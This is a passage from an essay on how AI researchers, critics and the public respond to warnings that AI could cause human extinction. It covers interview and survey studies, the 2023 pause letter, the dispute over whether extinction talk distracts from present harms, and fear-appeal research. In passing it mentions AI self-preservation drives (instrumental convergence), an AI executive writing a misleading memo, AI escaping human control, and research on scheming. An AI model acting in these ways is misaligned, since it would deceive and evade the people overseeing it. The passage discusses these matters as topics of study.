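Gates asked some of them whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said they had different priorities or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Ng had given similar reasons in 2015.

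### What lasted after five months

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, mainly to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. Gates also asked them, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes, and 12 (15%) said the interview had led them to do something new in their work.

These figures are high for a single conversation, but respondents weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, a smaller share than among those who had not. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded later, while others may have thought of better objections.

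The replies were also self-reports, given to the friendly interviewer who had paid the researchers. There was no control group. AI kept improving during those months and colleagues kept talking about it, so some of the 42 would have changed their minds anyway. If Gates had also interviewed a second random group for an hour about another aspect of AI, comparing the groups would have shown the arguments' effect. Experiments on persuasive conversations about other subjects have used such comparison groups.

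Twelve of the researchers interviewed later reported doing something new. All of them had either said that they wouldn't work on alignment research or given no answer. None were among the 13 who had expressed an interest in it, so a speaker who relied on how interested people sounded would have been wrong about who would act.

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates found almost no traits that predicted which researchers the interviews would affect. The exception was how researchers answered when asked, at the end of some interviews, whether they had changed their minds. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Of the 58 who answered, 24 said yes, but that share is inflated because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Some irritation did occur in these conversations, but nobody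 measured how much.

### Explaining instead of recruiting

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022), a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, describes between 100 and 200 less formal conversations, mostly with other PhD students. Some took place beside a conference poster with "questions welcome" in its title. People who walk up to such a poster are already curious, which may be one reason he found more openness than he had expected.

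He found that most people disliked alarmism. When he opened with the risk of extinction, they took him less seriously. He did better when he started with a technical problem, for instance that researchers can't see inside a neural network well enough to explain its behavior. He didn't hide his concern about extinction, and many conversations reached the subject, but usually only after half an hour.

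Hobbhahn sympathised with the reaction. He is also sceptical when people tell him that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed way either would do it. On this account, people who seem to dislike alarm are partly, and reasonably, asking how the harm would happen.

He also stopped trying to convince people. In his early conversations he had wanted them to consider working on AI safety, and most of those conversations felt like failures because hardly anyone changes career after one chat. Assuming he was right also made him less willing to engage with criticism. Later he only explained why some people were worried. He compared the earlier approach to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses, and thought an explanation left listeners freer to draw their own conclusions. This is what reactance theory would predict. But his explanations had improved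 over the same years, he had become more senior, and AI had become more impressive, so he couldn't tell how much the change of approach had helped.

Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn rarely changed what they did. PhD students needed publications, and many academics did not yet regard AI safety as a serious field. He therefore suggested safety topics close to their existing work. Someone who trained systems to pursue rewards, for example, might study how to design the rewards better. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety work, which he admitted he had once done himself. He later talked more with lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society and found them more receptive, but he still thought probably fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions.

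### Eight introductions, one panel of readers

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), by Gates and Collin Burns, describes a pilot study with about 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences. All participants went through the same eight written and recorded introductions to AI safety in the same order. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

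The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's talk about the interviews came second. The next three were an essay by Sam Bowman for fellow language researchers, John Schulman's replies to common arguments about alignment, and an article by Russell. The last three were a talk by Paul Christiano on current alignment research, an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI.

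Gates and Burns thought highly of the three lowest-ranked texts, which were also popular in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. The researchers wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Gates and Burns concluded that texts by machine-learning researchers for machine-learning researchers could be particularly useful.

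Readers of the results soon raised a serious objection, which is that the researchers may simply have agreed more with a milder claim. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could wipe out humanity, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith are the most direct about it. If the objection is right, the ratings are weaker evidence for the obvious lesson that a warning should be technical, calm and written by an insider, which the Puerto Rico organisers seem to have believed. The ratings also don't help anyone who wants to make the stronger claim, because following them would mean making a different one.

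Gates's talk (2022) is the best evidence against this objection, because it discusses existential risk at length and still came second. But its high rating may have other causes. The talk describes a survey of people much like its audience and answers the objections that such people raise. The participants also probably knew that Gates was running the study, and they had not yet been paid. Gates doubted that this had affected the ratings, since the participants had been happy to criticise.

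Another gap is that nobody asked the participants how far each text changed their minds. Readers can enjoy an article without changing their opinion, and they can keep thinking for weeks about one that irritated them.

### Separating tone from content

Softening the tone of a warning can easily change its content by accident. Hobbhahn compares two ways of raising the subject of extinction. One speaker says that there are plausible arguments for the danger but that even experts are highly uncertain. The other says, "We're all gonna die". Hobbhahn finds the moderate version clearly more persuasive, but it makes a weaker claim as well as sounding calmer. A listener who prefers it may think the second speaker is wrong and have no objection to the tone.

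A better experiment would test eight versions of a single argument. Each version would say either that advanced AI could kill everyone or that it could cause serious accidents, in either a calm or an alarmed tone, and would carry the name of either a respected machine-learning researcher or a philosopher from outside the field. All eight would state the same probability and give the same evidence. The researcher and the philosopher would both have to agree to sign every version, so that readers weren't deceived.

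The experimenters would give each participant one version at random. Before and after the reading, they would ask how likely the participant thought extinction and serious accidents were. Afterwards, they would also ask whether the text had felt like an accusation. If the alarmed versions raised estimates less than other versions making the same claim, tone would matter. If the only difference was that estimates rose less for extinction than for accidents, the difficulty would be the claim itself.

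A useful addition would be a text that uses the same kind of thought experiment to support a pleasant prediction, such as that AI will cure most diseases. The answers would help to distinguish motivated scepticism from a consistent objection to thought experiments.

Such a study would need many more people than the pilot had. If its effects were as small as most of those Thürmer and colleagues found for insiders and outsiders, it would need between about 290 and nearly 800 participants, by the usual calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two halves of the sample. If one researcher in ten accepted, the experimenters would have to invite between about 2,900 and 8,000.

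### A survey with randomly assigned readings

The closest attempt so far is the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Roughly one in eleven was an AI safety researcher, usually from the fellowship programme where Field ran the survey.

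More than three-quarters of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think a danger is worth studying and that public discussion exaggerates it.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their final goal. This is the idea behind Gates's AI chief executive and its misleading memo. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The alignment problem was better known, but a third had at most heard the name.

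People who knew concepts such as instrumental convergence tended to be more worried. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was -0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary and are worried. People who find a danger plausible are also likely to go on to read about it, in which case the worry came before the knowledge.

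People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them didn't know the term for this. In Gates's interviews, 30 of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment before.

Field then randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell about alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

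The researchers became slightly more concerned after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts did not differ reliably in their effects. Field suggests that people may be defensive and may find it hard to revise a settled view of the world. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and each text took less than five minutes to read. A study of that size would usually miss a shift as small as those Coppock found in experiments on politics, so it can't show that the researchers resisted or that an alarming text works as well as a sober one.

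The written comments are more informative. One respondent said of a reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another compared a forecast to "the same bullshit thinking" in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. That person was clearly annoyed, but also argued that having as many transistors as the brain has neurons would not give a chip human-level intelligence. Someone who replied only to the rudeness would miss this reasonable point about extrapolation.

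### Offence, unfamiliarity and disagreement

David Krueger, who had spent ten years in AI research, wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, April 2023) that he had at first assumed his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. He came to think that the main reasons were cultural and historical. After the field's earlier disappointments, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks, such as driving a car. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

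Field's figures support Krueger on that last point, and the psychology of outside criticism makes the rest of his explanation plausible. But it doesn't cover everybody. Many of Gates's interviewees heard the arguments from a courteous person who had time to answer questions, and still disagreed for reasons they could state. Unfamiliarity can't explain their answers, and offence probably doesn't explain most of them.

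Gates found signs that researchers with more standing to lose were more likely to accept the warning. Those who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities, and their work was more widely cited on average. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers rejected the warning mainly to protect their standing. Hobbhahn, however, found postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He thought their status might depend on their present field, but also that long experience had taught them that AI usually falls short of its promises. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, and Gates to three full professors, so neither had much evidence about the most senior researchers.

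None of these studies measured offence directly, and all of them could have missed the people who felt it most, because a researcher insulted by the subject can ignore the email. About nine in ten of the researchers Field emailed did not respond, for unknown reasons.

Andrew Ng had been a prominent sceptic since his remark about Mars. In the spring of 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng replied the following week in an open letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023). He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and he quoted several critics who thought such talk distracted from more urgent problems. But he also said he really respected two of the signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and felt an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood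 the risk. He was arranging to speak with people who might explain it to him, and he asked readers to suggest others.

It may have helped that this warning came from colleagues Ng admired, although AI had also advanced a great deal since 2015. Someone replying to Ng would not need to soothe him, because he had asked for a mechanism. Krueger had described one a few weeks earlier. He wrote that many people might choose to switch on a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it also had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

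## Critics of present harms and the extinction warnings of 2023

The warnings of spring 2023 also angered researchers who had been warning about AI for years. They had documented present harms, such as face-analysis software that made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. They already believed AI companies could do great damage, but they objected to the kind of damage the new warnings put first and to some of the people issuing those warnings.

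### Two warnings and a reply

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. They asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted outside audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to identify synthetic media.

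The second warning was the one-sentence statement that Andrew Ng answered. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leading scientists and executives had called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would help. They also mentioned a broad spectrum of urgent risks, but the sentence people signed named only extinction.

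The best-known reply to the pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published it on 31 March. In a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", they had argued that such models absorb prejudice from their training text, and that fluent output misleads people into imagining a mind behind it.

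### What hurt

The pause letter, which thousands of people signed, opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work it cites in support is "Stochastic Parrots", whose four authors regarded such intelligence as imaginary.

Google fired Gebru over the paper, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study by Silva and Serena Oduro, although Google said at the time that she had resigned. Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google. Now the press was favourably covering a letter that Elon Musk had signed. His foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some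 of us don't have."

A footnote in the letter made things worse by listing eugenics, next to human cloning, as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society has paused. The four replied that eugenics is a real and harmful practice that continues today. The word "potentially" must have looked careless at best to people who study racism.

Some people who warned about extinction also openly ranked it above present harms. Silva and Oduro quote an interview in which *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the risks Gebru had described. He answered that digital intelligence replacing us was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it is a poor reason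 to put the other issues aside, just as the danger of nuclear war is a poor reason to stop treating cancer.

The May statement added another grievance because its signatories included heads of the AI companies that the critics had been asking regulators to hold to account. One of them, Hassabis, ran the AI laboratory of Gebru's former employer. An essay in Undark suggested that pointing to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from company heads than dealing with the harm their products already do. Others called the statement marketing.

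### The reasons in the reply

The critics also gave reasons, which someone with no personal stake in the matter could share.

Their main argument was that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software seem to act by itself and so draws attention away from the responsibility of the companies that build and sell it. If a bank's program turns down Black applicants unfairly, a court can ask what data the bank used and who approved the program. People may forget to ask these questions if they think of the program as an agent with its own aims. This danger is real, but the pause letter demanded liability for harm, and a speaker can say that AI may kill everyone and still blame the people who built it.

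They also wanted different remedies, including laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, label synthetic media and answer for their products' output. The pause would have done little of this. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not affect systems already on the market. An artist whose pictures a company had already used without permission would have gained nothing from the pause.

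Finally, they agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI, but they didn't want to leave them to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money either. They wanted a say for the people AI systems affect most, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

The reply has weaknesses too. It said the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" and counted synthetic media among them, although it had just praised the letter's proposal for watermarks. It attributed the letter's concerns to longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, but people can fear extinction simply because they want their children to live. It also said little about why future systems could not become dangerous in the way the letter described. This omission matters because attention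 to that possibility is wasted if machines will never outthink us, but if they might, critics need to show that the attention does harm.

### The distraction argument

Critics usually argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. This argument is older than the 2023 warnings. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who in 2016 called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

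The argument has three premises. Attention is limited, since a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has only so many hours. Extinction talk takes up attention that would otherwise go to present harms. People whom AI is harming now need that attention, because companies and lawmakers seldom act without pressure. If all three are true, these people are worse off when the conversation turns to extinction.

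Few people would deny that attention is limited or that victims need it. The dispute is about whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. It might instead take attention from unrelated subjects, such as tax policy, or even attract people to the subject of AI who then learn about biased software. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 assumed a conflict when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public discusses risk, asked in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

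In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined a more detailed version of the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Critics had suggested that it might do so in four ways: by increasing hype and investment, by letting technology executives dominate policy debates, by helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and by leading politicians to write laws about systems that don't yet exist. For each, the paper asked whether it was happening, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms.

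They found most of these claims unsupported. They thought ChatGPT explained the rise in investment better than extinction talk did. They pointed out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long influenced policy, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But they conceded that some distraction was possible. Someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

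Their paper shows that critics had asserted causes without establishing them, but it doesn't rule out the harm, because California might have passed more laws on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The discussion of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 is less convincing. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the summit emphasised existential risk, but they think this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. A critic could reply that the organisers chose the subject, and that this choice is what the critics object to. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute.

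### What happened when people read the headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

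Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style or political slant.

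Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

If the distraction argument held for individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate risks. The table shows the changes compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a reliable result.

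| What participants rated about immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
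| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only change that meets the standard is an increase. The drop of 0.42 in the second study comes very close and is the only result that supports the critics, but it did not recur in the larger third study. By the usual calculation, the third study makes a drop of more than about a fifth of a point unlikely. Participants in that study still thought immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

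This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on a forum where many people fear extinction, took it much further, concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

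Her caution is right, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. The participants also answered just after reading five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and institutional agendas.

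### Research, rules and money

Silva and Oduro studied one of those institutions, academic research. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, but the number of them rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences were growing. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. There is no sign in these figures that ethics research shrank as safety research grew, though it might have grown faster if safety research had not.

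The same study found that the two fields rarely addressed each other's concerns. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their definitions, since they normally counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. Little of the safety work at the conferences was explicitly about human extinction. Just 28 safety papers covered scheming, biological weapons and other subjects close to catastrophe, while most of the others dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave.

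The critics have a stronger case about companies' own rules. Frontier labs publish frameworks that set out when a dangerous capability obliges them to act. Silva and Oduro report that these mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that only Nvidia's and Cohere's include discrimination. A lab's framework may therefore require it to hold back a model that helps someone build a bioweapon, but not one that puts Black job applicants at a disadvantage, although discrimination law may still apply.

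*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) finds a similar "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical ones on influential international agendas. It attributes the gap to power, private interests and geopolitics, which would not disappear if campaigners stopped mentioning extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords sided with the critics, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers.

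None of this research tracked funding. The distraction argument is most plausible there, because a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem cannot spend it on another. But to show that work on present harms lost money, someone would have to find out whether the donors would otherwise have funded that work or something unrelated, such as malaria nets.

### Attempts at repair

Baum called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and tried to reconcile them. He traced the futurists' priorities partly to a belief in equality. If all lives count equally, future people count too, and there may be far more of them. Baum found this ironic, because the same belief leads other people to fight racial bias. So futurists who neglect racial bias may seem harsh without believing that its victims matter less.

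He proposed instead distinguishing "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, from "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could both be societalists. They could encourage researchers to care about the effects of their work, study how to make any AI system more beneficial, and support policies that improve all AI. They don't need to agree on whether present or future harms matter more when a measure helps with both.

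This would help if the quarrel were only about timing, but "Stochastic Parrots" was also a complaint about power. The executives who signed the May statement could easily call themselves societalists, and a critic who blames them for the present harms has little reason to join them. Baum also advised that emphasising near-term AI would often help, because more people are interested in it. Messages about present harms also tend to do better in tests on the public. But critics will trust a speaker even less if he brings up victims of biased software only to introduce another subject.

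In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter also cited, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country full of convincing fake news may respond badly to a pandemic. This gives someone who fears extinction a reason to work on present harms, although it can also make those harms seem important only for what they might lead to.

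More recent efforts give people at risk a larger part in setting the agenda. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) starts from the human rights of those most vulnerable to harm from AI. It proposes an African AI safety institute and tests of AI systems in more than 25 African languages. This partly answers the complaint about who decides, because the "safety" programme it describes is one that Africans would run around their own needs. The Future of Life Institute has also moved closer to the critics' language. In October 2023, it published a joint letter with the campaign group Encode Justice on both present harms and emerging threats. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", a worry that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had raised three years earlier, though the similar wording doesn't mean that they had any part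 in writing the declaration.

Among researchers, such cooperation is still rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model judge how 3,536 papers on AI ethics and safety dealt with the other field, and checked some of its judgements themselves. They found 59 papers that brought the two fields together in a serious way and 32 that confronted the other side. About 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, more than four times the share of safety papers. More than 95% of all papers did not engage with the other field, so the public quarrel gives a misleading picture of the research. Many of these papers had no need to engage, since an author who is testing a loan algorithm for bias has little reason to discuss loss of control.

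Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several problems that the two sides could work on together. One that suits both particularly well is that methods for stopping a language model from producing toxic text can make it treat marginalised groups worse. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that such safeguards harm speakers of African American English, and nearly all of these papers were presented as ethics work. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could study such a safeguard together without first agreeing on the odds of extinction. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new professional body, is one place where they might meet.

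### Giving credit and keeping the claim

Suppose a speaker has been telling audiences, "Bias is a problem, but it won't matter if AI kills us all." She could say this instead:

"In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, which showed that companies will sell systems that fail people. I believe companies are now racing to build systems that could escape human control and kill everyone. I can't prove that the way they proved their case. But I want independent inspectors who can stop a release because the system fails people or because it could escape control, and I would want them even if I were wrong about extinction."

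In the new version, the speaker still says that AI could kill everyone. She credits named people with a specific finding, which is harder to mistake for politeness than a general remark about "important work on bias". She also admits that the evidence for the two dangers is different. The final sentence commits her to supporting inspections for bias alone, so she should leave it out unless she really would.

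The new wording only removes the suggestion that people whom AI is already harming can wait. Some critics would still object, because they may think that extinction is too unlikely to mention or that the inspectors would end up working for the companies. The speaker would have to answer these disagreements about evidence and power with arguments.

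## The public told that AI could kill everyone

Most people who hear an extinction warning have never built an AI system or campaigned against one. They have no profession or cause to defend, so the warning mainly threatens their safety and that of the people they love. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. Most of these studies have been on subjects such as smoking and disease.

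In a 1953 experiment, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures about tooth decay. The most frightening lecture worried the students most but changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. Listeners may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, or avoid the subject later by forgetting the message or playing down the threat. Someone told that AI will kill their children might well react in any of these ways.

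### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Other researchers found that frightening messages worked. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to account for both results with the extended parallel process model. In this model, listeners first judge the threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* explains that this includes how severe the danger is and how susceptible they are to it. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they give the message no more thought. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether a remedy works and whether they can carry it out.

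People's beliefs about efficacy determine how they respond to fear. Those who think they can avert the danger try to do so, which Witte called danger control. Those who think they can't avert it try to reduce their fear instead, for example by denying the danger or resenting the speaker, which Witte called fear control. A smoker who believes he can quit may throw away his cigarettes after seeing a picture of a diseased lung, while one who has failed to quit six times may decide that the picture is exaggerated.

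Suppose a campaigner says, "Some experts think AI could cause problems one day, and governments are looking into it." This message is low in both threat and efficacy. The model predicts that listeners will ignore it without becoming defensive, because nothing has frightened them.

She might say instead, "It takes two minutes to email your MP and ask for better oversight of AI." She has given listeners something easy to do but hasn't told them why it matters. A few may write to please her, but most will forget.

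Her third attempt is, "AI will probably kill you and your children within ten years, and nobody knows how to stop it." This combines a high threat with low efficacy. Listeners who believe her are afraid but see no way to reduce the danger, so the model predicts that many will try to get rid of the fear instead, by calling her a crank or changing the subject.

Finally, she says, "AI could kill you and your children. Companies need huge data centres to train the most powerful systems, so governments can find those data centres and stop the training. Your MP votes on this on Tuesday, and her office is counting calls." The threat is still high, but listeners now have a remedy and a way to help bring it about, so the model predicts that more of them will call.

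The last message is the hardest to give honestly. Someone who gets vaccinated gains some protection whatever the neighbours do, but a phone call to an MP protects nobody unless many other people call too and foreign governments act. The campaigner can say that MPs notice when hundreds of people ring and, if she believes it, that a treaty would work, but she can't truthfully promise listeners that they can keep their families safe.

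A listener who decides he can do almost nothing about AI may therefore be right. If he then goes back to thinking about his work, this counts as fear control under the model, but it may just be a sensible use of his time. It becomes defensive rejection only if he also can't bear the danger and so persuades himself that it isn't real.

### How well fear works

Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, from experiments on fear appeals between 1962 and 2014. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, so about 61% of the people who received the more frightening message scored above the comparison group's average. Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which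 fear appeals backfired.

As Witte's model predicts, messages that told people they could carry out the advice, or that it would work, had a larger average effect (0.43) than messages that didn't (0.21). But the model also suggests that frightening people without offering them a remedy has little or no benefit, and 0.21 is still a positive effect.

In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín cautioned that the experiments compared people who saw more frightening content with people who saw less, so one group was not necessarily afraid and the other unafraid. She also advised against relying on fear alone, because teaching people the skills they need to change would probably work better in most situations.

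The Dutch psychologists Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter think the case for fear is much weaker. In a 2013 meta-analysis they accepted only experiments that had varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Few experiments met this standard, and in those that did, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018 Kok and colleagues went further and called the belief in fear appeals false. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* explains that they were unconvinced, for example, by studies that found benefits from frightening pictures on cigarette packets, because those studies had not considered whether smokers felt able to quit. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their article, one co-written by Albarracín. Critics accused Kok and his colleagues of reading the literature one-sidedly.

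Both sides agree that efficacy helps, but they disagree about what fear does without it. This matters for AI because an honest speaker often can't offer people much they can do about the risk. Tannenbaum's figures suggest that an extinction warning would still have a small effect, while Kok's argument suggests that it would change nobody's behaviour and might make some people defensive. Kok's side applies a stricter test, which leaves it with few supporting experiments. Tannenbaum's average rests on far more evidence, but it includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

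Research on vaccination shows how large that gap in the evidence can be. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening content made no difference to how many had a tetanus jab. Albarracín's claim about backfiring also has at least one apparent exception. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Nyhan and colleagues found that images of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

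### Gloom about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than tooth decay does, because one person can do little about it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One used gloomy material to arouse negative emotions, while a control group read a literary passage.

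The gloomy material raised participants' willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% (likely range 9.8% to 14.6%), the largest gain in the experiment. Other methods were the most effective at strengthening belief in climate change and support for policy, but the gains were only 2.3% and 2.6%. Participants agreed to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy, which is something people can do about climate change.

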